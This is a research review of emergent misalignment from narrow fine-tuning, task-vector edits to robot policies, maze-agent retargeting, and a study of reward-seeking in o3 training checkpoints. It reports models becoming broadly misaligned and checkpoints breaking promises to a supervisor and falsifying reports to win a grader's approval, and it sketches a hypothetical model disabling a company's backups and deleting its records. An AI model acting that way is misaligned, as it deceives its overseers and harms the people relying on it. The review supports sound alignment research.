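For example, a rise from 50% to 75% gives a score of 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. Training on good answers to the same prompts had almost no effect. The most affected model also lost nearly seven percentage points on ability tests, which may explain part of its score.

Models that look equally misaligned on the original eight questions often misbehave in different ways. When two models had identical misalignment rates on those questions, their largest difference on any one behaviour was typically 0.28, four times what resampling the questions would produce. Training on insecure code produced an average misalignment rate of 0.00 on the eight questions but raised the discrimination score by 0.18. If narrow training gave all these models the same goal, such as harming people, their behaviour should have been more alike.

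Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found that the same task can produce noticeable broad misbehaviour or almost none, depending on how the model is fine-tuned. This is a problem for the view that a task is a goal. They first repeated Betley and colleagues' insecure-code training on an open coding model and found misalignment in 6.6% of coherent answers, compared with the 4.7% originally reported. They then fine-tuned a general model, Qwen2.5-32B, on the same code in two ways. With a small LoRA add-on, 3.4% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 0.3% when they trained all the weights. The dataset and the loss were the same, so in the sense used in task arithmetic these were two vectors for one task. The difference depends on the data, since training all the weights on bad medical advice gave a rate of about 22%.

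### Mixing misaligned vectors

In *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging*, Zhou and Rodolà (2026) applied weight arithmetic to the effect directly. They started with a model fine-tuned on bad medical advice and mixed its weight change with another:

τ_mix = (1 − λ)τ_medical + λτ_other

Mixing the medical vector with one from training on risky financial advice kept 83–96% of the broad misalignment expected from the two, at every λ tested. An equal mixture with a vector from harmless training kept about 1%. The medical and financial vectors therefore seem to share something that survives mixing. We would expect this if both had instilled the same goal, but also if they had instilled some other shared trait.

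The harmless vector also weakened broad misalignment faster than it weakened the bad medical advice. In Qwen2.5-14B, a mixture with λ = 0.4 kept 10% of the broad misbehaviour and 37% of the bad medical advice. If the advice was just one expression of a general aim to do harm, it is a little surprising that more of it remained. But a weakened goal might persist longest in the setting where training had reinforced it.

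### Blocking the persona subspace

A popular explanation is that the model has started playing a different character. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose that pre-training teaches a language model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. People who slip security holes into someone else's code are more likely than others to be malicious, so training on such code should make the Assistant more like a malicious person, even when the subject isn't code.

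Nadaf looked for traces of such a character in Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf gave the model the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as cautious. Since the response was identical, the difference in the model's activations should reflect who was supposedly speaking. For each of four subjects (code, medicine, finance and sport), Nadaf kept the four directions that captured most of the difference. These span a small subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional activation space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the subspaces for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces.

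Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on harmful data while blocking the shared subspace. If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span it, blocking replaces the activations h with

h − UUᵀh

so that nothing remains along those directions. In other runs, Nadaf left the activations alone and removed the same directions from the weight gradient, the signal that tells training how to change each weight.

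| Intervention | Broad misalignment | Comparison | Narrow trained behaviour (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the subspace in the activations during training | 0.0% | 27.7% unblocked; 27.5% with a random subspace blocked | 0.000, down from 0.902 |
| Block it in the weight gradient during training | 26.6% | 26.7% unblocked | 0.819, down from 0.902 |
| Add it to the activations of the original model | Up to 45.4% | 0% with nothing added | Not applicable |

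Blocking the activations prevented the broad misalignment but also eliminated the narrow behaviour the training was meant to teach. The narrow behaviour was scored from the same alignment ratings, so anything that made all the answers more aligned would have lowered that score too. Nadaf can't tell whether the block removed the model's tendency to misbehave or its ability to represent a bad character at all.

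The activation runs trained seven types of weight matrix and the gradient runs trained only two, so the table does not show that the persona exists in the activations but not in the weights. The gradient result shows only that a model can become broadly misaligned without changing those two types of matrix along the subspace. One plausible reason is that later layers can turn a change outside the subspace into activity inside it.

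The last row of the table matters more for task arithmetic. Nadaf produced broad misalignment in the original model without changing any weights, so that model already contained most of what produces the misbehaviour. The task vector may do little more than activate it. If so, adding the vector to a network that lacked the persona subspace shouldn't make that network misaligned, and it would be misleading to say that the vector carries a goal.

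Nadaf also tried to remove the persona from finished task vectors by deleting the part of the weight change that lay along the subspace. This part made up only 0.3% of the whole, and deleting it did not reduce broad misalignment, though another way of relating the subspace to the weights might work better. Drake and Eberstadt's results are another reason to doubt simple fixes. When they pushed a model's activations away from a similar persona direction while training it on bad medical advice, broad misalignment rose from about 24% to about 50%.

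All of Nadaf's measurements come from one model, in which the original effect is weak. After Nadaf trained it on insecure code, 1.8–5.2% of its answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5–8.0% after training on the same code presented as material for a security course. The model's answers therefore did not reproduce the original result for this control.

### Spread in a world without harm

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (May 2026), Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues studied what determines where misbehaviour spreads. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sport) with four kinds of request (advice, tutoring, critique and summaries), and fine-tuned models on bad answers from one combination at a time. The misbehaviour spread more to the same kind of request on a new subject than to a new kind of request on the same subject. Some requests leave more room for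 harmful answers than others, but that can explain at most part of this pattern, because models trained on bad tutoring misbehaved much more than models trained on bad critiques when both were given the same tutoring prompts.

Askin and colleagues then built synthetic worlds with the same structure and no harmful content. Each prompt is a sequence of abstract steps, written in made-up tokens. The subject determines which steps can occur and in what order, and a rule determines which of them form the answer. Every rule has an "aligned" and a "misaligned" variant. For one rule, the aligned answer is the last step and the misaligned answer is the first, although neither is better. They pre-trained a small network on every combination of subject and rule, fine-tuned it to give the aligned answer in all of them, and then fine-tuned it to give the misaligned answer in one.

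The misaligned variant spread to other combinations of subject and rule. It remained common on new subjects when the rule stayed the same, but became much less common when the rule changed, even if the subjects were similar. It also spread further for rules that the network had learned well.

Nothing in these worlds can be harmed and no character in them is good or bad, so broad spread from narrow training doesn't require a malicious goal or persona. Misbehaviour may still spread in language models for additional reasons, since their training text is full of people whose traits go together. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found that boosting single features inside aligned models could make up to 62% of answers misaligned. They searched a million web documents for the sources of these features and found recurring stories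 about villains and domination.

### A goal, a character, a belief or a rule

At least four things could have spread from the narrow training, and each should lead to different behaviour once a model acts over many steps. Suppose a company asks a misaligned model to move its records to a new server, and the model has access to the backups.

| What spread | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| A goal of harming the company | Disable the backups before deleting the records, and look for another way if it can't delete them |
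| A malicious character | Act as a villain would, perhaps with careful plotting, but stop when given a different character to play |
| A belief that damage is wanted | Damage the records openly, and stop when the company objects |
| A shared output rule | Choose badly at each step without coordinating the choices, so that the backups may survive |

The breadth of the misbehaviour supports the view that a task vector can carry a goal, but its weakening on prompts less like the training data counts against it. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested models on 822 prompts chosen because each allowed a harmful answer. The further a prompt was from the training data in the original model's activations, the less harmful the fine-tuned model's answers were, with an average correlation of −0.73. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing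 the content roughly halved the rate of misalignment. A model with a general goal of doing harm should act on it wherever it can, whatever the prompt's format or distance from the training data. For three of the four datasets, though, the nearer prompts were also more open-ended, which may explain part of the correlation.

These were all single answers, whereas *AM-Bench* (2026) tests models as agents. It finds that misbehaviour rises with threat and opportunity and is close to zero without them. It tested ten released models, not narrow fine-tunes, so it didn't measure what a task vector adds. Its results do suggest that anyone comparing a fine-tuned agent with the original should give both the same threats and opportunities.

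Nadaf's and Vetter and colleagues' interventions support the reading that narrow training brings out a villainous character. But when Li, Dai and colleagues told the original models to act evil, the harm in their answers had almost no consistent relation to distance from the training data. Fine-tuning therefore has a different effect from prompting a model to play a general villain. Costa and Vicente found that the fine-tuned models also became worse at staying in character. They had each model answer a moral questionnaire ten times as each of 100 different people. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's ratings for the same person and question differed by at least four points on a scale from 0 to 5 in 109 of 3,000 cases, compared with 2 cases after training on secure code. This instability is hard to reconcile with a steady villain, though the researchers tested roles they had assigned,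 not the model's usual one.

A character can also have goals. If a model played the same villain in every situation and kept finding new ways to do damage, then on Dennett's view the villain's goals would be the model's own. Explaining the misbehaviour by a persona is an alternative to explaining it by a goal only if the aim disappears when the role changes. Marks and colleagues leave open whether a language model has any agency beyond the Assistant it plays.

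Narrow training may give the model **a false belief about what people want**. The security-course control fits this explanation well, because a model trained on requests for insecure code has no reason to infer that people want bad answers in general. Drake and Eberstadt used a similar change of framing, called inoculation prompting, and reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 0.0%. But Marks and colleagues explain such results by the model's character, because doing what someone asks is not a sign of malice. Telling the fine-tuned model that the user wants safe advice could separate the two explanations. A model that had misjudged the user's wishes should improve, while one with a malicious character might not. Neither explanation easily accounts for Drake and Eberstadt's finding that two training methods used the same examples but only one led to broad misbehaviour, since the examples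 gave the same evidence about the author and the request in both cases.

A shared output rule could also explain the spread. The synthetic worlds show that a rule can spread by itself, and the effects of distance and format fit this explanation. So does the sensitivity to wording, since an agent pursuing an outcome would have no reason to respond differently because of a few random tokens. When Li, Dai and colleagues added one or a few such tokens to the end of a question, the harmfulness scores for different versions of the same question ranged over more than 50 points out of 100, on average.

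But the rule would have to be very abstract. To connect insecure code with praise for enslaving humanity, it would have to be something like "give the answer that a careful, well-meaning person would avoid", and a network that follows such a rule needs some representation of that person. In single answers, following this rule is hard to distinguish from playing a bad character. Over many steps, the behaviour could differ, because a villain would leave the backups alone only if they didn't matter to the plan.

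## What happens when the edited system is a robot policy that acts over many steps?

Researchers scored nearly all the edits described so far on single answers. Robot policies allow a harder, closed-loop test, in which each movement changes what the cameras show next. A robot that pursued an outcome would have to correct its own mistakes on the way. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, subtracted task vectors from robot policies and ran the edited policies from start to finish in a simulator.

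### Ten tasks in one kitchen

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes camera images and a written instruction and returns a short series of arm movements. It then receives new images and repeats the process. Developers usually start with a model trained on images and text and fine-tune it on recordings of people operating a robot. Wang and colleagues mainly edited MergeVLA (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which combines a vision-language model with a smaller network, the action expert, that computes the movements.

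They tested it on LIBERO-Goal, part of a simulated benchmark that Liu, Zhu and colleagues introduced in *LIBERO* (2023). LIBERO-Goal has ten tasks, such as opening the middle drawer of a cabinet, turning on the stove, and putting a wine bottle on a rack, which use the same objects in the same arrangement and differ only in what the robot has to achieve. The benchmark defines a goal as a function g that is 1 when the scene meets a condition, such as the drawer being open, and 0 otherwise.

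This function decides whether a run counts as a success, but training doesn't use it. The policies learn by imitation, with a loss that measures how far their movements differ from those of a person doing the task. So "goal" here means an instructed outcome, which is not the training objective and may not be what the policy pursues. An instruction may not even work as a description of an outcome. When Liu and colleagues replaced the descriptions with labels such as "Task 5" on another set of LIBERO tasks, their policies learned about equally well.

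### Robots without instructions

In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave six robot policies an empty instruction in the LIBERO-Goal kitchen. All six moved the arm in every one of 200 runs. Five completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of runs. The policy with the highest rate, π₀.₅, most often put the bowl on the plate. Each policy's most frequent task stayed the same whether the instruction was empty, "do something" or "xxx". The most frequent task differed between policies in identical scenes, so these tendencies must have come from training.

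The two policies that Jang and colleagues tested further carried out the requested task in 92% and 96% of runs when the instruction was meaningful. When told to do something impossible, such as painting the cabinet red, they completed some other task in 61% and 73% of runs. Instructions therefore determine which outcome these robots produce, but not whether they act. Prohibitions may also fail. *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model* (2026) reports that negated instructions had no detectable effect on which task OpenVLA, another robot policy, carried out.

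A policy's favourite task may be a goal in the strict sense or just a habit. The result from a given starting position often changed with the random seed, and Jang and colleagues didn't test whether a policy would find another way to reach the same outcome if its usual route were blocked.

Success on LIBERO-Goal depends unusually heavily on the instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) withheld the instructions from a version of OpenVLA, and its success on LIBERO-Goal fell from 97.9% to 10.0%, about what a robot would score by doing the same one of the ten tasks every time. On LIBERO-Object, where each task is to put a particular item in a basket, success fell only from 98.4% to 98.2%, so the policy must have inferred the task from the scene.

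### Subtracting one skill at a time

For each of the ten tasks, Wang and colleagues trained a specialist from a shared starting point θ_base and computed its task vector τ_i. They then subtracted the vector from a policy that could already do all ten tasks:

θ_edit = θ_multi − ατ_i

Here α has the same role that λ had earlier. Unlike the pre-trained network in the CLIP experiments, θ_multi already has the skill, so subtraction may do no more than remove it again.

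Wang and colleagues ran each edited policy 20 times on every task, first with α = 1. Five edits suppressed the target skill and spared much of the rest, three failed to suppress it, and two destroyed the whole policy. They then chose the best α for each of the five suppressed skills and tested again from 20 new starting positions. The table gives the other nine skills' average success as a percentage of what it was before the edit.

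| Subtracted skill | Success at that skill, α = 1 | Other skills kept, α = 1 | Other skills kept, new starts (chosen α) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the middle drawer | 0% | 44% | 78% (0.75) |
| Put the wine bottle on the cabinet | 0% | 64% | 65% (1.0) |
| Open the top drawer and put the bowl inside | 5% | 51% | 48% (1.0) |
| Push the plate to the front of the stove | 0% | 65% | 65% (1.0) |
| Put the cream cheese in the bowl | 15% | 64% | 4% (1.25) |
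| Put the bowl on the stove | 100% | 44% | Not tested |
| Put the bowl on the cabinet | 30% | 10% | Not tested |
| Turn on the stove | 100% | 37% | Not tested |
| Put the bowl on the plate | 0% | 0% | Not tested |
| Put the wine bottle on the rack | 0% | 0% | Not tested |

From the new starting positions, all five targeted skills stayed at 0% success, and the other skills kept 52% of their success on average. Four of the five edits reduced at least one other skill to zero. The trade-off is clearest in the cream-cheese edit, where raising α from 1 to 1.25 eliminated the target skill's remaining success and nearly all success on the other skills.

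Subtracting the vector for putting the bowl on the stove had a stranger effect. That skill stayed at 100% success, while the other nine lost more than half of theirs. Here a vector's name is a poor guide even to its effect on skills, let alone goals. Wang and colleagues suggest, but haven't shown, that the specialist's vector doesn't match how the ten-task policy encodes that skill.

The effect also depends on the random order of the training data. Wang and colleagues trained the middle-drawer specialist three times, changing only that order, and subtracting each resulting vector with α = 1 left success at 0%, 70% and 5%.

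### Is the effect specific to the vector?

Wang and colleagues tested whether a random edit of the same size as the task vector would also stop the robot policy from opening a drawer. It lowered success on the middle drawer only from 100% to 75%, so the suppression depends on the vector's direction. But the random edit also lowered success at putting the bowl in the top drawer from 95% to 40%. This two-stage task seems fragile, so some of the damage other edits do to it may have nothing to do with drawers.

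Adding the middle-drawer vector to the ten-task policy reduced its success at opening the drawer to 50%. Wang and colleagues emphasise the contrast with subtraction, which gave 0%, but the result also counts against a simple picture in which adding the vector strengthens the skill, or a wish to open drawers, and subtracting it weakens it. On that picture, we might expect addition to improve success, or at least not reduce it.

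They also compared subtraction with methods that need data during the edit. All of them reduced success on the middle drawer to 0%, so the comparison is about the other nine skills, tested from the new starting positions.

| Method | Mean success on the other nine skills |
|---|---|
| No edit | 93.3% |
| Subtraction, α = 0.75 | 73.9% |
| Gradient ascent on the drawer data | 0.0% |
| NegGrad+, which also trains on data to be kept | 66.1% |
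| Gradient-Difference, which does the same in another way | 88.3% |
| Retraining on the other nine tasks only | 95.6% |

Subtraction did fairly well for an edit that takes less than a second, though it requires a trained specialist for the skill.

Wang and colleagues reworded the drawer instruction in three ways. The original policy succeeded with these versions in 80–95% of runs and the edited policy in none, so the edit affected more than the response to the original wording. They also tested where the change takes effect by editing parts of the network separately. Editing only the vision-language model reduced the success rate to 0%, while editing only the action head left it at 80%.

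We can't conclude that the edit changed what the robot was trying to do and left its ability to move intact. About 97% of the vector's squared length lies in the vision-language model, so the edit to the action head was much smaller. The vision-language model also does more than select a task. *VLA-Forget* (2026), which removes behaviours from robot policies by further training, lists three places where an unwanted behaviour can originate: the visual encoder, the layer that links images to words, and the language model, which holds habits of action. An edit to these parts could change what the robot recognises, how it interprets an instruction, or which movements it tends to make.

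### Small errors over many steps

Most of these edits damaged other skills even though the ten vectors were almost perpendicular, with cosines between 0.003 and 0.018. Across 56 pairs of skills, the cosine had almost no correlation (−0.03) with how much subtracting one skill's vector damaged the other skill. The average cosine was also nearly the same in four sets of LIBERO tasks, although the damage differed greatly between the sets.

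Errors accumulate when a robot policy runs in a closed loop. Suppose a robot has a 0.1% chance of making an unrecoverable mistake at each step. Over 300 steps, it succeeds with probability 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%. If an edit raises the chance of a mistake to 1%, which would be hard to notice in any single movement, the success rate drops to about 5%. Real policies can recover from some mistakes, and their errors aren't independent, but the example shows how a small change in each action can ruin a whole run.

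Wang and colleagues similarly observed an edit that caused less error per step than another but did far more harm over a full run. Subtracting the middle-drawer vector raised the average error on recorded movements by 0.09 and left success at putting the wine bottle on the cabinet at 90%. Adding that vector together with the one for putting the bowl on the stove raised the error by only 0.05, but success with the bottle fell to 0%.

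The damage to other tasks is evidence about what the vectors contain. As with the mouse, losing a competence should harm other tasks that need it, whereas losing a goal should not. On LIBERO-Object, where every task involves picking something up and putting it in the basket, subtraction suppressed three of the four skills tested, but average success on the other skills was only 5.8%. This fits the loss of a shared pick-and-place ability, though it could also reflect general damage. If MergeVLA relies on the scene as heavily as the policy Fang and colleagues tested, LIBERO-Object is a poor place to look for separate instructed goals.

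The results on LIBERO-Goal are less clear. After the middle-drawer edit with α = 0.75, successful runs out of 20 fell from 17 to 7 on the top-drawer task and from 19 to 8 on putting the wine bottle on the rack, which involves no drawer. The robot still turned on the stove every time.

Similar edits to two other policies, OpenVLA and π₀.₅, also suppressed the targeted skills on LIBERO-Goal. Average success on the other skills was 51% and 55%, respectively. On the benchmark's long tasks, it was only 3% for π₀.₅.

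### Combining robot skills

Combining vectors harms robot policies far more than it harms CLIP. Wang and colleagues subtracted k vectors at once, each scaled by 1/√k, which keeps the total size of the edit roughly constant because the vectors are nearly perpendicular and of similar length. Average success on the skills they meant to keep fell to 10% with two vectors and to 0% with three or more. Making the vectors exactly perpendicular before subtracting them didn't help.

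Combining specialists by addition also fails. Adding one specialist's vector to θ_base gave a policy that opened the middle drawer in 95% of runs, but adding the average of two specialists' vectors gave a policy that could do neither task.

Fu and colleagues had the same problem when they tried to merge specialists for four sets of LIBERO tasks. Plain task arithmetic gave 0% success on all four. They found that most of the weight changes worth keeping were useful to only one specialist. The action experts were also trained from scratch, and their last layers ended up very different. To overcome this, MergeVLA gives each set of tasks its own final layer and a mask that switches off the merged weight changes that would interfere. A router selects the mask and final layer based on the robot's first observation. The merged policy succeeded in 90.2% of runs, compared with 96.7% for the specialists.

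That result is useful for engineering, but the merged policy works partly by switching between specialists, so the result is no evidence that two aims can combine into one the way they did for Abel and Ho's rat.

Merging works better when the policies have more in common. According to *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging* (2025), blending a general robot policy with a version fine-tuned on a new task makes the resulting policy more reliable in unfamiliar conditions and preserves older skills. *χ₀* (2026) merges policies to compensate for gaps in the demonstrations used to train them, and chooses the mixture by testing it on recordings of recoveries from mistakes. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) merges a robot policy with the vision-language model it came from, to restore understanding of images and text that fine-tuning had weakened. All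 three papers treat what they merge as skills or knowledge, and their methods don't depend on the weights containing a goal.

### Relearning the drawer

Wang and colleagues next ran a relearning test to check whether the subtracted skill was gone. They fine-tuned the edited policy on the middle-drawer task again and did the same with θ_base, which had never learned it. If the skill was gone, the two should have learned at about the same speed.

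| Starting point | 0 steps | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ_base, never trained on the task | 0% | 0% | 100% | 95% | 80% |
| Edited policy | 0% | 85% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Unedited ten-task policy | 100% | 100% | 85% | 100% | 95% |

After 250 steps, the edited policy opened the drawer in 17 of 20 runs, while the other policy still failed every time. Wang and colleagues conclude that subtraction probably masked the skill without deleting it, though they tested only one skill and one training run.

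The edited policy was still capable of opening the drawer under Shah and colleagues' definition, because so little tuning brought the skill back. The edit removed a goal, in their thin sense of the word, and left the capability. The test doesn't show what the robot pursued while failing.

The comparison may also exaggerate how much of the skill survived. MergeVLA's action expert starts from scratch, so θ_base had probably never controlled a robot. It had to learn to move an arm as well as to open the drawer, while the edited policy could already do most of the other tasks. Even so, θ_base reached 100% by step 500.

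A fairer comparison would be the policy that Wang and colleagues trained, for another purpose, on the other nine tasks but not on opening the middle drawer. It failed to open the middle drawer in all 20 runs, but it opened the top drawer and put the bowl inside in 18 of 20. If this policy also learned to open the middle drawer within 250 training steps, the edited policy's quick recovery would show only that it could still use the arm. If it took much longer, that would show that something specific to the middle drawer had survived the edit.

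Fast relearning would not show what the edit had changed. The policy could recover quickly if the edit had removed the goal but left the skill intact, broken the link between the instruction and the movement, or made the movement slightly inaccurate.

### What did the robot do when it failed?

Wang and colleagues report success rates, but neither the paper nor its supplement describes what the robots did in failed runs. A robot that scored 0% on the middle drawer might have opened the top one, reached for the handle and missed, frozen, or moved its arm aimlessly. CLIP's score on handwritten digits fell below chance, but the robot's score can't, because a randomly moving arm would almost never open the drawer. A robot that deliberately kept the drawer shut would therefore score the same 0% as one that had forgotten how to move.

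Jang and colleagues' scoring captures much that a success rate leaves out. They checked the conditions for all ten tasks after every step, so they could tell when a robot had completed a different task. If it completed none, they recorded whether it touched anything and whether the arm moved at least 5 centimetres. In the table, the "expected" task is the one the benchmark would normally request from that starting position.

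| Policy and instruction | Completed the expected task | Completed any task | Other behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅, empty | 9.0% | 94.0% | Most often put the bowl on the plate |
| SmolVLA, empty | 0.0% | 2.5% | Touched the stove first in 198 of 200 runs |
| SmolVLA, "do something" | 0.0% | 0.0% | Moved without touching anything in 76.5% of runs |

All three score below 10% on the usual success rate. But π₀.₅ was competently doing something else, while SmolVLA, a smaller policy, either went to the stove and achieved little or moved through empty air.

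Other researchers have also begun to measure more than whether a robot succeeds. *From Intention to Execution* (2025) records whether the robot shows the correct intention and whether it tries to use the wrong object. On one of its tasks with a negated instruction, a fine-tuned policy showed the correct intention in every run but succeeded in only 11%. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) counts successes with and without hallucinations about the state of the scene. Such counts could help show when an edit has changed something like a belief.

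A robot policy can also score low on a task it is able to do because it does a different task instead. Fang and colleagues gave policies new instructions in familiar scenes, and the policies often carried out the task they had learned there. Removing the object needed for the old task raised average success on the new instructions from 20% to 40%, so the policies were already able to do some of the new tasks.

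Suppose a policy with the middle-drawer vector subtracted puts the bowl on the plate when told to open the drawer. The edit may have given the policy a new target, or it may have stopped the policy from interpreting the instruction, so that it does whatever it does when the instruction is "xxx". Running the unedited policy with an empty instruction would show whether putting the bowl on the plate was already its default.

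## How have researchers separated what a system aims at from what it can do?

Two studies outside task arithmetic come closer than the robot experiments to isolating what a system aims at. In one, researchers redirected a maze-solving agent without changing its weights. In the other, they changed what a language model believed about its grader, the automated process that scores its answers, and checked whose wishes the model then followed.

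### Sending an agent to a chosen square

Langosco and colleagues, who trained the coin agent, also trained networks to find cheese in mazes. They trained one network only on mazes with the cheese somewhere in the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the cheese was elsewhere, this network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined the network's internals to find out why.

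They first collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The network reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered even after accounting for the number of steps. The network therefore seems to be drawn to cheese that is close in a straight line, even if the walls make the route long. It has at least two aims, and the layout of the maze affects which one it pursues.

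The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. Eleven of these channels have high activations where the cheese is. When Mini and colleagues set a single activation in one of the eleven to a large positive value, the network often moved to the matching part of the maze instead of to the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese and targeted each square in turn. For a target t steps from the start, the score is

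P = [π(a₀|s₀) × π(a₁|s₁) × … × π(aₜ₋₁|sₜ₋₁)]^(1/t)

where π(aᵢ|sᵢ) is the probability that the network takes the correct step from the i-th square on the route. The root makes short and long routes comparable. In 13 × 13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average score of 0.647, and editing all eleven gave 0.695. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better still, so the network probably has other cheese-seeking mechanisms that Mini and colleagues did not find.

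These scores show only partial control. A network that took each correct step with probability 0.647 would complete a ten-step route without a wrong move 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% of the time at 0.695. It would reach the target more often than that, because it can recover from a wrong move. Editing raised the score at every distance from the usual route to the corner, but targets farther from that route remained harder to reach.

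A maze is a good place to look for retargeting because reaching a new square takes skill. These mazes have no loops, so there is only one direct route to each square, and the correct turns depend on both the walls and the target. When the researchers chose a square and made the edit, the network often found its way there, using the same weights as before. It would have wandered or got stuck if the edit had damaged its ability to navigate, and walked into walls if the edit had swapped left and right. In terms of MEG, "reach that square" would be a better predictor of the network's moves after the edit than before.

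### Did the goal move, or only the cheese?

Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as "redundant, distributed, and retargetable". But the eleven channels track where the cheese is, so editing them may have changed something closer to a belief than a goal. A mouse that still wants cheese but wrongly thinks there is some by the door will navigate competently to the door.

Two of their other experiments support this reading. In one, they replaced the activations in the eleven channels with activations recorded in a different maze. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, this changed the network's preferred move at the fork in 11% of cases. When the cheese was in a different place, it did so in 40%, and in the examples they show, the network behaved as if the cheese had moved.

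In the other experiment, Mini and colleagues computed a "cheese vector", the activations with cheese in the maze minus the activations without it. Subtracting this vector made the network much less likely to head for the cheese. They conclude that the subtraction probably stops the network from detecting cheese at that location. In many mazes, it had the same effect as hiding the cheese from view. A vector from one maze also worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of the same position, whereas a vector that removed the desire for cheese should work wherever the cheese is.

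Adding the cheese vector did not make the network seek cheese more. Adding a vector for the top-right corner did attract the network to the corner, but subtracting it had no clear effect. As with the robot's drawer vector, addition and subtraction did not have equal and opposite effects.

Even if the edit changed a goal, it is little evidence about whether the weights are modular. Typing a new address into a satnav changes where the car goes, but it doesn't show that a programmer could easily remove the code that handles addresses. The maze network already had to handle cheese in different places, so it needed a changeable signal for the cheese's location, and the researchers changed the value of that signal. A task vector would instead change how the network computes and uses the signal, in every maze.

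Adding a fixed vector to the activations is a partial exception because, as Mini and colleagues note, it is like adding a bias term, and biases are among a network's weights. But this network uses ordinary convolutional layers, which have one bias for each channel and apply it at every position. Changing that bias could raise the activations across the whole map, but not at one square alone. And if someone fine-tuned the network to seek a different object, we couldn't predict from these experiments whether τ would change what the network recognises, what it approaches or how it finds its way.

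### Changing a belief to reveal a goal

Even if editing a belief can look like editing a goal, researchers can change a belief on purpose to find out what the goal is. For example, a pupil who wants good marks and one who wants to understand the subject may study the same chapters until they hear that the exam will cover something else. The pupil who wants good marks is then more likely to switch chapters.

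Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. A model trained by reinforcement learning may come to pursue whatever its grader rewards, which they call reward-seeking, or it may do what its users or developers want. The two kinds of model behave alike as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

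Stating the grader's preference in the prompt is a poor test, because a capable model may disbelieve the statement or recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues therefore used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented articles, memos and transcripts that treat some claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had found that this often produces something that behaves like a real belief. For example, they trained a model on documents in which cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, then tested whether it used the wrong temperature when writing code for a smart oven. The method was less reliable for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

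Changing one belief about the grader wasn't enough to show what a model was aiming at. In early experiments, Højmark and colleagues took a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership and gave it documents about a fictional EU law that favours list comprehensions, a compact way of building lists in Python. The model concluded that the leadership must want to comply with the law, so it wrote list comprehensions. Its behaviour followed the EU's preference even though it was still trying to please the leadership.

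They solved this by putting two parties in conflict. One copy of the model learns that the grader G prefers some feature f, while another party D prefers the opposite, ¬f. A second copy learns the reverse. If R is how often the feature appears in a copy's output, the gap is

R(G prefers f, D prefers ¬f) − R(G prefers ¬f, D prefers f)

The gap is positive if the model follows the grader, negative if it follows the other party, and zero if it follows neither. Most of the features were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Any capable model can write either, so differences in competence are unlikely to explain which one it uses.

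### Keeping a promise for the grader

Højmark and colleagues studied checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from a capabilities-focused training run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model needed a restricted tool to finish a coding task, but it could get the necessary permissions only by promising a supervisor never to use that tool. Documents in the test described either a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, or the reverse.

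| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint was clearly able to either keep or break its promise, and the grader's supposed preference largely determined which it did. A second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, showed the same pattern. For coding style, Højmark and colleagues compared every pair among the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law at four points in the run. The gaps in favour of the grader grew overall, while those between the other parties changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later checkpoints had simply become more responsive to whatever the documents described.

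Turner's argument that reward is not what a trained system wants doesn't rule out systems that come to value their grader's approval. The late checkpoint seems to be such a system, at least on these tasks. It pursued approval by different means, including quotation marks and broken promises, as one would expect of a goal in the strict sense. But the test can't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or as a way to protect some other aim. A more innocent explanation for the coding style is that a model that wants to write good code might treat the grader as the best judge of it, though this doesn't explain the broken promises nearly as well.

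### Does the test find a preference that someone planted?

Højmark and colleagues checked their method on three copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. They had trained one copy to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. To make each copy, they instructed the model to act for one party and kept the runs in which it did. They then rewrote the reasoning in those runs so that pleasing this party appeared to be the model's own aim, and fine-tuned the model on the rewritten runs.

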